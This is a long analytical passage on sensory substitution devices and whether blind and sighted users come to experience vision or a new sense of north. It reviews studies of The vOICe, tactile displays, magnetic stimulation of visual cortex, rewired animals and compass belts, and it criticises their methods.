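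The implant gave GB flashes of light. He said he could distinguish things with it but that, because he had once had sight, he could not call this seeing. The peephole in his door gave him "a kind of flash" but no round hole, and the image vanished if he stopped moving his head for two seconds. Yet he regularly used the word "see" for the EyeMusic, although it reached him through his ears and he once needed 43 seconds to identify a banana with it. He insisted that he could not tell someone a shirt was green without seeing a green shirt.

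Maimon and colleagues conclude that GB's reports strengthen the deference view and weaken the dominance view. They trust his judgement because he remembers sight. But a flash of light is about as plain a visual quality as there is, and GB did not apply the word "see" to it. He seems to have used the word for recognising things in detail, through any sense. He also spoke of hearing details "with the musical eye", his name for the EyeMusic. His choice of verb is therefore weak evidence about the quality of his experience.

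His remarks about colour are better evidence, because neither hearing nor touch has colours. After training, he saw yellow as soon as anyone mentioned it. He saw purple, which the EyeMusic does not code, more slowly and with some effort. He thought he had already had this ability and that training had strengthened it, and he was sure the EyeMusic had improved his recall of visual memories. He also called the experience "a whole new space", but he compared it to using a part of the brain that had slept for years, which could equally describe the return of something old.

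### Lights from a line on the palm

Individual enthusiasts cannot show how common such experiences are. Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011), in *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, gave the same training to 18 blind volunteers and ten blindfolded sighted people. They used no camera. A plate with 1,536 small pins pressed a vertical, horizontal or oblique line into the palm for 0.3 seconds, once every second. The trainees kept the hand still and tried to tell which way the line ran. They trained for an hour a day, five days a week, for three months, and each felt more than 200,000 lines.

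Everyone improved with training. Before it, the blind volunteers missed 15 percent of the lines and got the direction wrong on another 7 percent. Afterwards they made each kind of error less than 1 percent of the time. The sighted volunteers missed 17 percent of the lines before training and 2 percent after.

During the last three weeks, seven of the blind volunteers reported, without being asked, that they saw flashes of light during the stimulation. The flashes grew into lines that ran in the same direction as the line on the palm and became more vivid with time. Four of the seven also said the touch had faded. One, a girl of 16, said she could see the line but did not feel it. The other 11 blind volunteers denied any visual sensations when the experimenters asked directly, and none of the sighted volunteers reported any.

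The experimenters listed when each blind volunteer had lost their sight and whether they could still perceive light. Grouped by age at the loss of sight, the results look like this:

| Lost sight | Volunteers | Still perceived some light | Reported lights during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From birth | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Between ages 1 and 12 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| At 16 or later | 7 | 1 | 1 |

None of the four people blind from birth reported lights, though two of them had slight light perception. Of the seven people who reported lights, four still had some light perception. The other three had none, but they had been able to see until they were 9, 12 and 35. This suggests that the experience depends on some past or present contact with light, but 18 people is a small number to divide up in this way. Ortiz and colleagues also acknowledge that their main findings come from analyses made after the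 fact.

Blind volunteers who reported seeing light did no better at the task than those who did not. Both groups ended up making almost no errors, and those who reported no light pressed the button slightly sooner on average, after 560 milliseconds compared with 617. Good performance is therefore not a sign of visual experience, which supports Prinz's complaint that writers infer the quality of an experience from the skill that comes with it.

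The study is also a problem for the sensorimotor theory, since Hurley and Noë expect passive trainees to keep feeling the input as touch. Ortiz's volunteers were not allowed to move their hands, and the lines appeared at random whatever they did. They had no sensorimotor rules to master, yet seven of them reported lights.

A defender of the theory could reply that experiencing a glowing line is not enough for seeing. Pressing on a closed eye also produces light, but not the perception of an object. None of the volunteers said that the line seemed to be part of something in the room, and one placed it on a "dark screen". Guarniero, by contrast, described objects laid out in space without mentioning brightness. So a visual quality and the perception of outside objects may depend on different things. But the theory would still not explain the lights, and a full account of why seeing feels as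 it does has to explain the experience of light.

Ortiz and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. After training, the strongest response in the people who reported lights had moved to the visual areas at the back of the brain, while the blind people who reported none showed no such response. The experimenters conclude that activity in the visual areas is linked to the conscious experience of seeing. However, the sighted volunteers also had their strongest responses in visual areas after training but reported no lights, so such activity is not enough to produce the experience, at least in blindfolded people with normal sight.

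### Revived imagery

The main rival explanation of all these reports is that the devices prompt visual imagery. Someone who knows the code can picture what a sound stands for, and with enough practice the picture may come automatically. It would have a real visual quality, but one the person already knew from sight, and the sound would only determine what they pictured.

This explains why users see things that the device does not convey. RS's device could not have given him brush strokes, nor could PF's have given her colours. GB, whose implant does not convey colour, said that when he knew a door was brown he "saw" it as brown, but he accepted that he was only imagining the colour.

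It also fits what sighted people report after very little training. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues trained 16 sighted adults with The vOICe for three hours and compared them with 16 who had no training. The trained group rated from 1 to 5 how much the experience resembled hearing, seeing and other senses. Hearing scored between 4.7 and 4.9 throughout. The average rating for vision rose from 3.4 before training, when participants knew the sounds only from a short listening test, to 3.9 afterward, so most of the resemblance to vision cannot have come from the training.

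The ratings for vision also rose and fell with what the participants had in front of their eyes:

| What participants had just done | What they could see | First rating for vision | Second rating for vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening test, before and after training | Lines on a screen in many of the trials | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Matching a sound to one of four pictures | The four pictures | 4.1 | 4.3 |
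| Pointing to a circle on a table | Nothing (blindfolded) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Judging the slant of a line | Nothing (blindfolded) | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues attribute the differences to the task, since recognition depends on shape and pointing on distance. They found a clear difference between these two tasks only among participants with better hearing. But judging the slant of a line also depends on shape, and it scored as low as pointing. A simpler explanation is that the experience seemed more visual when there were pictures to look at. The ratings are therefore poor evidence that the sounds themselves had taken on a visual quality.

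The same experiment included a more objective test, modelled on the Stroop task. Participants heard one of four sounds, each The vOICe's version of a slanted line, and pressed the key for that sound while trying to ignore a line shown on the screen at the same time. Before training, it made no difference whether the line matched the sound. After training, participants were right 92.7 percent of the time with a matching line and 87.5 percent with a mismatched one. They scored 92.0 percent with no line, so the mismatched lines reduced accuracy and the matching ones did not help.

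The untrained group showed no such effect in either session. But the direct test of whether training made the difference is whether the effect of a mismatch changed more between sessions in the trained group than in the untrained one. This three-way interaction had a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Response times showed no effect of matching either, though the experimenters had asked for accuracy, not speed. The result is suggestive but needs repeating with more people.

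If the effect is real, trained listeners automatically connected the sound with a direction, but that would not show that they saw anything. In the original Stroop task, people are slow to name blue ink when it spells "red", though the word does not look red to them. Any well-learned code should produce such interference, so Deroy and Auvray's comparison with reading explains the result as well as imagery does. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues leave open whether the interference arises in perception or in thought, and whether it is specifically visual.

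GB's colours could have been mental imagery even though they came by themselves. Maimon and colleagues note that people usually form mental images voluntarily, but a tune can run through someone's head uninvited and still be imagined. GB's yellow also came when he heard the word "yellow", with no signal from the device. Maimon and colleagues add that perception and imagery use many of the same brain mechanisms, so the line between them may not be sharp. Even if it is not, the quality GB experienced would still be one he had known before he went blind.

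The fading of touch is harder to explain. People who picture a line while something presses on their palm normally still feel the pressure, but four of Ortiz's volunteers said that they hardly felt it or no longer felt it. They may have attended so closely to the image that they neglected the touch. Nobody tested whether they could still detect a light tap on the palm while the lights were brightest, which would have helped to show whether inattention was the cause.

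Only one of the seven volunteers who lost their sight at 16 or later reported lights, although they should have had the most visual images to draw on. Long disuse does not explain this, since three of the other six had been blind for only 10 to 12 years. Ortiz and colleagues suggest that touch can take over the visual areas only if those areas have had some stimulation from the eyes, but not so much that their connections have settled. Alternatively, people who remember sight well may be quicker to recognise that a mental picture is imagined than people who went blind at three or four. The results do not settle which explanation is right, but they do show that having seen is not enough to make a trained person report seeing.

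### Users blind from birth

Revived imagery cannot explain visual experience in someone who has never seen, so one clear case of such a person having visual experience through a device would refute the claim that it always depends on memory. The results from Ortiz's four volunteers do not rule out such a case, because the volunteers had no camera to control, and both Bach-y-Rita and the sensorimotor theorists think that control matters. People who have used The vOICe while moving about are a better test.

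Two such people wrote to Meijer. MT, blind from birth, could tell a compact disc from a floppy disk on her desk within two weeks of starting. She could also tell whether a lamp was on, and she liked getting a "snapshot" of things instead of feeling her way round them. More than three years later she thought the device had made her more aware of her surroundings, but she was "not sure I'd go so far as to call it seeing". AS had worn the device for about a year and a half when he wrote that it was not the same as seeing as others do, but also that he could see now and had a chance to learn to live all over again.

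Maimon and colleagues quote a third user, also blind from birth, who went further and reported a feeling of "actually seeing this thing" with the EyeMusic, which the user found weird and very new. Other users' reports are enthusiastic but don't address whether the experience is visual. In *Perception of Graphical Virtual Environments by Blind Users via Sensory Substitution*, Maidenbaum, Buchs and colleagues (2016) had congenitally blind users walk down a computer-generated street, picking out houses, trees and crossings by sound. The users said they felt immersed in the scene, but people can also feel immersed in a radio play, so this doesn't show that the experience was visual.

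None of these people describes light or colour as PF and GB do. AS mentions being able to see the sunrise, but The vOICe plays bright things loudly, so he may have meant only that he could tell when the sun came up. Blind people also use the verb "see" in everyday talk, as MT did when she tripped over a baby's activity seat and decided to look down and see if she could see it, so the word alone is even weaker evidence of visual experience here than it was with GB.

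Even if Prinz is right that people blind from birth could not recognise a visual quality as visual, they know what touch and hearing are like and can say whether an experience is unlike both. "Very new" is at least a partial answer to that question. The person might have been describing a visual quality, a quality that sighted people do not experience either, or the strangeness of learning the shape of something out of reach. It would be more useful to ask how the experience differs from hearing a sound, and whether the person still hears the sound, than to ask whether it is seeing.

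The strangeness of learning shapes at a distance may be enough to explain why using a device seems like a new kind of experience to blind people. *Missing images*, a 2025 review of memory and imagery, finds that people blind from birth have good tactile and auditory imagery, sometimes better than that of sighted people. Their spatial images are less accurate and less vivid, especially for things they cannot touch, such as wild animals. Researchers still disagree about whether these images are somewhat like pictures or closer to descriptions in words. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, a 2023 review that covers 11 studies of substitution devices, concludes that blind people can build mental images of spatial scenes from sound and touch, whatever age they lost their sight. It also finds that this "blind vision" differs from sight. A device could thus let people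 who have never seen form a mental layout of a room from a distance for the first time, without giving them anything like brightness.

Recent experiments have mostly not asked blind people what the experience is like. *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2026) tested blindfolded sighted adults and limits its conclusions to how quickly people learn. These participants can supply their own visual images, so even their descriptions would not help with this question. In *Representations of visual-to-auditory sensory substitution in the visual cortices*, Hamilton-Fletcher, Paszkowski and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of people who went blind early and people who went blind late as they listened to a substitution device. These are the right groups to compare, but the scans can show what the sounds are like only if the listeners also describe their experience.

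## Whether the brain area or the source of input fixes the quality

If activity in the visual cortex always brought visual experience, brain scans could show what a blind listener experiences without relying on the listener's report. William James expected something like this in 1890. He imagined splicing the nerves so that the ear fed the brain's centre for seeing and the eye fed its centre for hearing, and thought people would then "hear the lightning and see the thunder". Hurley and Noë call this cortical dominance. The opposite is cortical deference, in which signals from the ear would still be heard wherever in the brain they arrived. Nobody has spliced a person's nerves in this way, but after blindness or amputation, parts of the cortex receive input from sources other than their usual ones, and surgeons have produced the same kind of rerouting in animals.

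### Magnetic pulses over the visual cortex

Researchers can study what activity in a patch of cortex feels like by stimulating it and asking the person what they experience. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) makes this possible without surgery. A coil held against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse, which sets off a current in the cortex underneath. The pulse can cause a sensation or a twitch, or disrupt what that patch was doing. Sighted people who receive pulses over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, often see phosphenes, flashes not caused by light.

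In 1997 the neurologist Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) to the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age while they identified Braille or embossed Roman letters by touch. The pulses made them get letters wrong. Hurley and Noë report that these readers felt dots that were not there, missed real ones, or could make no sense of the dots. Similar pulses had no effect on sighted people's performance by touch.

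Hurley and Noë conclude that activity in these readers' visual cortex had come to produce the feeling of touch. But the readers had their fingers on real dots throughout, so their touch cortex was already giving them tactile experience. The pulses may only have disrupted a later stage of processing that identifies the pattern of dots.

A sensation that arises when nothing is touching the skin is better evidence. Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia in blind subjects*, looked for one in people learning to use an electrode grid on the tongue, much like the BrainPort. They gave pulses over the visual cortex before and after a week of training. Maurice Ptito, a member of the same group, led a second study in 2008 with blind Braille readers. Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues (2011), in *The nature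 of consciousness in the visually deprived brain*, review both:

| Who received the pulses | What they felt or saw |
|---|---|
| Sighted people before tongue training | Flashes of light |
| Sighted people after tongue training | Flashes of light, and nothing on the tongue |
| People blind from birth before tongue training | No flashes |
| People blind from birth after tongue training | Tingling on the tongue, in some of them |
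| Sighted people who did not know Braille | Flashes of light |
| Blind Braille readers | Tingling in the fingers, in some of them |

The tingles were brief, and their strength and position depended on where the coil was placed. People whose visual cortex responded over a larger area when they used the tongue display also had more spots where a pulse set off a tingle. Among the Braille readers, the person with the most finger sensations was also the best reader. The sighted trainees had done the tongue task as well as the blind ones but felt no tingles, so skill with the display was not enough to produce them.

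Both studies concluded that the quality follows the source of input. For device users, this means that activity in the visual cortex produces an experience of touch. That supports cortical deference but counts against the idea that users come to see. The trainees' visual cortex had begun to respond to the display, and when the experimenters stimulated it, the trainees felt the display's tingle on the tongue, with no experience of light or of an object in front of them. Hurley and Noë could reply that a pulse of stimulation gives trainees nothing to explore, and so no chance to use the sight-like skills they have learned.

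The tingle might have come from the touch cortex rather than the visual cortex. Kupers and colleagues think the training strengthened existing connections between the brain's touch areas and the visual cortex, because a week is too short for new pathways to grow. If those connections run both ways, a pulse over the visual cortex could excite the touch cortex, which would then produce its usual sensation. James could accept that result. If this explanation is right, disrupting the touch cortex at the moment of the pulse should make the tingle fade.

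The other reason is that these people had never been able to see. Pulses to their visual cortex produced no flashes even before the training, so as far as anyone could tell the area had no visual quality to lose. So the experiments show at most that the area acquired a tactile quality, not that it gave up a visual one.

### Visual cortex that used to serve the eyes

The results look different in some people who could once see. Breedlove and Dowdle (2024), in *Topographic mapping of visual sensations in a completely blind individual*, describe NS, a woman who lost her sight when her retinas degenerated. When she picks up a mug, she sees a mug. The image is definite and involuntary, and it lasts as long as she thinks the mug is in her line of sight.

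Breedlove and Dowdle had NS handle a 3D-printed wedge and bar inside a brain scanner. Every eight seconds she turned the wedge to another of 16 positions or moved the bar to another of nine. In a sighted person, neighbouring points in the view activate neighbouring points in the visual cortex, forming a map that is upside down and reversed from left to right. NS's visual cortex had a very similar map of the objects in her hands.

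NS's case is close to what James predicted, since input from her hands reaches her visual cortex and she has visual experience. Breedlove and Dowdle distinguish her images from ordinary imagery because hers are involuntary and definite. As with GB's colours, these features do not rule out imagery, and a well-practised image of a mug might also produce a map. Whether or not her experience is imagery, its quality is one that NS knew before she went blind.

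Sounds had a similar effect on another person, who had suddenly gone blind and saw flashes when hearing them. The flashes always appeared straight ahead, even when the sound came from the side or from behind. A magnetic pulse over the person's visual cortex produced flashes in the same place. The sounds seem to have triggered the flashes without determining where they appeared.

These cases suggest that visual cortex keeps its visual quality if it once served the eyes, but can take on another quality if it never did. The lights that Ortiz's trainees reported largely fit this rule. Hurley and Noë consider a rule like this and object that, even if true, it does not explain why early rerouting would allow a change that late rerouting does not.

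Synaesthesia may be a counterexample to the view that a brain area rerouted early in life takes on the quality of its new input. Synaesthetes who see colours when they hear words have done so for as long as they can remember, and one imaging study found that spoken words activated a colour area in their brains. That would be early rerouting in which the area keeps its old quality. But unlike the visual cortex of someone born blind, a synaesthete's colour area still receives its normal input from the eyes, so it never loses what gave it that quality.

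The evidence is mixed for people who went blind late. Cohen's group studied people who had lost their sight at around 14 or 15, and found no activity in the visual cortex during Braille reading and no effect of TMS on the reading. But *Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* reports magnetic recordings with much earlier and stronger responses to a touch on the finger in late-blind adults than in sighted ones. If touch commonly reaches the visual cortex of people who went blind late, experiences like NS's should be common too, but they were rare among Ortiz's late-blind trainees.

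### Phantom arms

The touch cortex contains a map of the body in which the face lies next to the arm. After an arm is amputated, its patch no longer gets signals from the arm, and signals from the face appear to spread into it. Some amputees who are stroked on the cheek feel the stroke both there and on the missing arm, so activity in the patch still feels like touch on the arm even though the input comes from the face. Hurley and Noë use this as an example of cortical dominance, though they add that the displaced feelings can be very unstable over time.

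Phantom arms show that a brain area can keep producing sensations that seem to come from the same part of the body when its input changes. They do not show whether an area for one sense would keep producing experiences of its usual quality if it received input from another, because strokes on the arm and the cheek both feel like touch, though they differ in where they seem to be. The case therefore has less bearing on devices than it may seem to.

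### Rerouted ferrets and hamsters

Animal surgery comes closer to James's thought experiment. In newborn ferrets, researchers redirected nerves from the retina to feed the auditory cortex on one side of the brain, which no longer received its usual input from the ears. As the ferrets grew, that cortex developed a map of the visual scene, and some of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

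The researchers then taught the ferrets to make one response to lights and another to sounds, presenting both to the normal side of the brain. Next they showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired auditory cortex could register. The ferrets gave the response for lights. If they had heard the lights as sounds, they should have given the response for sounds. The researchers concluded that the animals were seeing with what had been their auditory cortex.

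Hurley and Noë report that Ned Block accepts that the rewired cortex had taken on a new role, but doubts that this shows a change in the quality of the ferrets' experience. A ferret could choose its response by some feature of the stimulus other than how the stimulus feels. Lights have positions in a detailed scene, which the rewired cortex mapped, so a ferret could have sorted the lights correctly on that basis even if they had an auditory quality. The test also allowed only two answers, so an experience unlike both sight and hearing would have been recorded as one or the other.

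Experiments on hamsters have the same limitation. Kupers and colleagues report that hamsters with a comparable rewiring learned to tell visual patterns apart as well as normal hamsters did, and lost the ability when the experimenters destroyed their auditory cortex. Some cells in the auditory cortex of the rewired hamsters responded equally well to lights and to sounds. These results are very good evidence that the hamsters used their auditory cortex to see, but not evidence about what seeing was like for them.

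Hurley and Noë think the human studies rule out Block's kind of doubt, because people can say what they feel. They can report tingling in their tongues and fingers, but it is still unclear which cortex produced it.

### Visual cortex at work without sight

None of this supports inferring from a brain scan that someone has visual experience. Kupers and colleagues measured the brain's glucose use at rest in 12 people blind from birth and 13 sighted people. The visual cortex of the blind group used about 15 percent more, so this area can be more active in someone who has never seen than in a sighted person.

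In people blind from an early age, some of what the visual cortex does has little to do with perception. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, a review, reports that TMS over the visual cortex makes them worse at remembering words, as well as at reading Braille and locating sounds. Nobody supposes that a remembered word is a visual experience for someone born blind. The review also describes an expert Braille reader who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, so her visual cortex was necessary for reading by touch.

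Many researchers now think that parts of the visual cortex specialise in a task and accept input for it from any sense. The visual word form area, which responds when sighted people read print, also responds when people blind from birth recognise letters with The vOICe. Another region responds to pictures of human bodies and to body silhouettes that blind people hear through the device. Auvray concludes that the visual cortex "might not be purely visual".

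Experiments with sighted people show that these visual regions contribute to touch. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, nine sighted adults who had taken a course in reading Braille by touch judged whether strings of Braille letters were real words. They still read slowly, at 3 to 17 words a minute. Magnetic pulses over the visual word form area made their judgments less accurate.

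The most detailed case is movement. A region towards the side of the brain, called hMT+, responds when people see something move. Kupers and colleagues describe sighted people in whom the front part of this region also responded when a pattern of dots moved under their fingers, while activity in the back part fell. In blind people, the whole region responded to the moving dots. Pulses over the front part made blindfolded sighted people worse at noticing when a turning pattern under their fingers changed speed. The region also responds to movement traced on the tongue by electrodes.

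This evidence weakens the inference from activity in visual areas to visual experience. Sighted people use hMT+ both when they watch a wheel turn and when they feel one turn, yet the two experiences are quite different, so activity in that region cannot be all that makes the first one visual. The region might contribute an awareness of movement that both experiences share, as Martin and Le Corre suppose for space, or it might contribute nothing conscious and only improve people's judgements.

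Likewise, if a blind person's word form area responds to letters presented through The vOICe, that suggests the person recognises them by a process that readers of print and Braille also use. The letters could still sound like tones throughout. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues argue more generally that activity in visual areas does not entail visual images, and cite the tingling tongues as their example.

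### Whether rerouting has produced a quality of neither kind

Input to an unusual brain area could also produce a quality that belongs to neither the area nor the source, an outcome that neither James nor Hurley and Noë predicted. Stiles (2015) proposes something close to this in *Behavioral and fMRI Measures of Crossmodal Plasticity Induced by Auditory Sensory Substitution*. Stiles argues that because the ear picks up the signal and the visual cortex processes it, using an auditory sensory substitution device is neither pure hearing nor pure vision, and is better regarded as "a third type of subjective sensation".

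The scans in the thesis show that after training with The vOICe, visual regions responded to its sounds even when people were only listening or were busy with a task meant to distract them. The response was therefore more automatic than earlier researchers had assumed. But a signal can take an unusual route through the brain without producing an unusual experience. The blind Braille readers' signals also went from touch receptors to visual cortex, and when the experimenters stimulated that cortex, the readers reported tingling in their fingers.

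None of the human cases provides an example of a new quality of experience. People with no visual experience reported feeling touch, while people with past visual experience reported seeing light. The amputees felt a familiar kind of touch in an unusual place. The ferrets and hamsters might have had experiences unlike those of any normal animal, but no test so far could have detected them.

The cases are few, and people with an odd sensation may describe it with the nearest ordinary word, such as "tingling". Still, if rerouting readily produced new qualities, someone in these experiments would probably have described one. All the rerouted signals also came from a sense that people already have. A compass belt instead takes information that no human sense carries, the direction of north, and sends it along the ordinary route from the skin to the touch cortex. Both the source of input on the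 body and the brain area are then those of touch, so if either fixes the quality, the signal for north should feel like a buzz on the skin.

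## Whether the compass belt gives a new sense of north

Researchers at the University of Osnabrück in Germany have had people wear a compass belt for six or seven weeks and then asked them what it was like. They wanted to find out whether the signal for north comes to feel like more than a buzz. Many of the sighted wearers said they had come to perceive space in a new way.

A report of this kind could mean that the wearer has a new quality of experience, a feel of north that differs from touch as much as hearing does. It could also mean that the wearer has a richer experience of space, in which the direction of home or the railway station is always present to them, as it sometimes is to anyone who knows a town well. Or the wearer may have stopped noticing the buzz while it still guides their movements, so that they seem to know which way to go. The last two changes can occur together, and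 neither requires a quality that people did not already have.

### The first wearers

Nagel, Carl and colleagues (2005), in *Beyond sensory substitution*, set out to create new sensorimotor contingencies "and, hence, a new quality". Their belt had 13 motors, which ran one at a time because wearers found several at once irritating. People wore it during all their waking hours for six weeks.

The group distinguished four degrees to which a wearer might integrate the signal. In weak integration, the signal helps with some tasks, though the wearer may have to attend to it. In sub-cognitive integration, the wearer can use it partly or wholly without attention, as a practised reader takes in the meaning of a word. In strong integration, the wearer cannot help using it, so a belt that pointed the wrong way would cause errors, much as a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet even to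 people who know better. In the fourth degree, a new modality, mastery of the signal takes the wearer beyond touch and may bring a new quality of experience that could be hard to describe to anyone who has not had it.

Experiments can measure weak, sub-cognitive and strong integration because these concern what wearers do. The most direct evidence of a new quality of experience is what wearers say, and the group expected them to struggle to describe such a quality.

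According to the summary in *Sensory augmentation for the blind* (Kärcher, Fenzlaff and colleagues, 2012), the belt helped wearers in several navigation tasks. It also affected how quickly their nystagmus adapted. Nystagmus is an involuntary drifting and jerking of the eyes, which spinning can bring on. Because it is a reflex, the belt's signal seems to have reached processes that work without deliberate thought. Half of the wearers reported a perception that was new to them.

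The change in the reflex does not support these reports, because it would be equally good evidence of automatic processing if every wearer had felt only a buzz. Kärcher and colleagues also describe the reported experiences as changes in spatial perception, which fits the richer-space reading.

### A blind man who felt only vibration

Kärcher's group studied one blind man, R.B., in much more detail. He was 48 and had been completely blind for 15 years. He was already good at navigating by compass direction, which he usually worked out from the warmth of the sun. He wore a belt with 30 motors for about eight hours a day over six weeks.

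In one test he stood at a landmark in a park or by a lake and turned to face another landmark that the experimenter named. He wore the belt in the park but not by the lake, and his median error was smaller in the park by nearly half. This difference was present from the first session. When he first wore the belt by the lake, in the fifth session, his errors fell there too.

In another test, the belt's benefit did depend on practice. An experimenter led him along a winding path in a hall while he kept four numbers in mind, then left him to walk straight back to the start. Before training, the belt made no significant difference. After six weeks he did significantly better with it than without it, but four weeks after the study ended the advantage was gone. Kärcher and colleagues take the result as evidence of sub-cognitive integration, because remembering the numbers occupied his attention.

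R.B. nonetheless said that he had always perceived the belt's information as vibration, and he denied that his experience of space had changed. The vibration did become less noticeable. In the first two weeks he felt phantom vibrations after taking the belt off in the evening, but he later said of perceiving the vibration at all, "I really have to concentrate." His experience is a nearly pure example of a vibration that drops out of awareness while it continues to guide action.

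The belt also led him to correct his mental map by 20 degrees and to notice slight curves in long roads. He seems to have experienced this as better information about a familiar kind of space.

Kärcher and colleagues suggest that the people who reported a change in 2005 may have been those with the best prior grasp of compass directions, or those who trained most. R.B.'s grasp was excellent, so a good grasp cannot be enough by itself. Some grasp of directions does seem necessary for using the belt. The group had earlier tested a man blind from birth, who gained nothing in a pointing task for several weeks and then improved rapidly once someone had described the surroundings to him. Deroy and Auvray's comparison with reading would predict this, because on their account a signal is useful only if it connects with something the user already knows.

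### Eight of nine wearers

The most cited report comes from a single study that the Osnabrück group published in two parts. *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, König and colleagues, 2014) analysed what the wearers said, and *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016) added the measurements. The two articles are therefore not independent evidence that wearers' experience changes.

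Nine young adults wore a compass belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks. The belt had 30 motors, and the vibration shifted to the next motor with every 12 degrees the wearer turned. Five others wore no belt. Both groups spent about an hour and a half a day on outdoor activities such as walking and cycling, and the researchers asked them to pay attention to how they perceived space. The researchers had chosen people who were highly motivated and good at describing their own experience.

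After seven weeks, eight of the nine wearers and none of the controls answered yes when asked in a weekly questionnaire whether they had developed a new sense of space. Kaspar and colleagues concluded that the wearers perceived space differently, not that they perceived the magnetic field. Wearers were more aware of their position relative to the things around them, many had a larger mental map, and an object's alignment with north or east had become a feature of the object.

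Wearers did not perceive the magnetic field, but this does not rule out a new quality of experience. Sighted people see coloured things, and colour is a quality, even though they do not perceive electromagnetic waves as such. If north had acquired a quality of its own, it might well have been a quality of places and directions.

The comparison with the controls is weaker than it looks. The controls had no device, so they had no reason to expect a change. The wearers had a belt that buzzed all day, and every week they answered a question that hinted at what it might do. A second control group, with belts whose buzz had nothing to do with north, would have shown how many people answer yes for those reasons alone. König's group also suggest comparing active wearers with people who train passively, since the sensorimotor theory predicts that only active wearers should change.

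The rest of the questionnaire asked people to rate how far they agreed with statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings rise and fall together, to sort the wearers' 13 statements into four sets. The average rating for each set rose over the seven weeks.

| What the statements are about | Rise per week among wearers | Rise per week among controls |
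|---|---|---|
| How streets and places lie in relation to each other | 0.11 | 0.007 (not significant) |
| Trust in one's sense of direction | 0.13 | Not compared |
| What the belt's signal feels like | 0.24 | Wore no belt |
| Attending to the belt | 0.16 | Wore no belt |

A rise of 0.11 a week adds up to about two thirds of a point between the first questionnaire and the last. The rise was significantly steeper than in the controls, whose scores barely changed, so the belt, or the expectation that came with wearing it, raised the scores.

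The researchers call this first set "space perception", but its statements are mostly about knowledge. Wearers agreed that they could judge better how streets relate to one another, that they found it easier to say where places lie, and that they always knew where they were in relation to home. Someone who had spent seven weeks with a good map and a pocket compass might agree with all of these. The rise shows that wearers felt better informed about the layout of their surroundings, which could happen without space coming to seem different to them.

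### Two opposite statements with the same sign

The steepest rise was in the set of statements that bears most directly on the quality of the signal, and this rise is also the hardest to interpret. In a factor analysis, each statement has a loading, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely the answers to it follow the common trend of its set. Two statements that contradict each other should have loadings with opposite signs. But in this set, the statement that the wearer perceives the belt's information as vibration had a loading of 0.87, and the statement that the wearer perceives it not as vibration but as something different had a loading of 0.91.

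The simplest explanation is that the researchers reversed the scores for one of the two statements before the analysis, as researchers often do with contradictory questions. But they mention reversing a scale only for the statements about attending to the belt. What the rise means depends on what they did:

| Scoring of the two statements | What a rising score would mean |
|---|---|
| Only "as vibration" reversed | The signal felt less and less like vibration |
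| Only "not as vibration" reversed | The signal felt more and more like vibration |
| Neither reversed | Wearers agreed more and more with both statements |

Only the first row would support a new quality of experience, and the third statement, that the wearer still feels vibration after taking the belt off (loading 0.83), counts somewhat against that row. If the researchers scored the statement as worded, the first row would mean that people felt more vibration in the evening as the signal felt less like vibration during the day. This is possible, but R.B. had his phantom vibrations in the weeks when the real ones were most prominent. The three statements fit together naturally in the second row, which would mean that the belt came to feel more like a vibrating belt.

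If the researchers reverse-scored neither statement, wearers who said that the signal felt like vibration also tended to say that it did not. They may have meant that they felt both the buzz and a direction, which would fit the mixed view. Or they may have become more willing to agree with any statement about the belt. The average answer to each statement in each week would show which explanation is right. Without those averages, the steepest rise in the study is not evidence for any of the three readings. The sorting of the statements is also uncertain, because nine people could have completed at most 63 weekly questionnaires in total.

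The statements about attending to the belt have a smaller problem of the same kind. They describe the wearer as consciously concentrating on the belt and always being consciously aware of it, so a rising score would normally mean that the belt took up more attention. König and his colleagues mention briefly in their discussion that this scale is inverted, so the rise means that attention fell. That fits what several wearers said in interviews, but the scores are evidence that the buzz faded only if the remark about the scale is correct.

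### Sleep, brain scans and walking back to the start

The researchers expected that learning to use the belt would resemble learning a skill such as riding a bicycle, and that it would affect the wearers' sleep. Eight of the nine wearers gave usable sleep recordings. They spent more of the first night of training in REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements, than they had before the study (p = 0.037 on a one-tailed test). By the end of training the difference had disappeared. The group had predicted this pattern, but the first day of wearing a vibrating belt might disturb sleep even without any learning.

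The researchers had also predicted a rise in sigma power, the strength of brain waves between 12 and 16 cycles per second, but found a significant fall, which they explained afterwards by comparing it with another study of sensory substitution. Even if both sleep results hold up, they are evidence that wearers learned something, and people learn many skills without acquiring a new quality of experience.

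The brain scans have a more serious limitation. People lay in a scanner, watched a simple virtual landscape move past, and then pointed back to where they had started. In half of the trials, a belt signalled a virtual north. Before the seven weeks of training, the secondary touch cortex responded differently when the belt was on, and afterwards it did not. This change could have come from doing the same task a second time rather than from training. The controls were also scanned twice with a belt on, and the change over time did not differ significantly between the two groups in any region examined.

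The two groups did differ in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation and was more active in the controls. The researchers link this to the landmarks and city maps that the controls relied on. But the difference is an average over both scanning sessions, one of them before any training, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Finally, both groups walked back to the start of curved paths, much as R.B. did, while remembering four numbers. Wearers did not improve significantly more than controls, and the belt did not help significantly in either group. The researchers suggest that the paths were too complicated, and that wearers could rely on the balance organs of the inner ear because the walks were only about 20 metres long and took less than a minute. With 14 people, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

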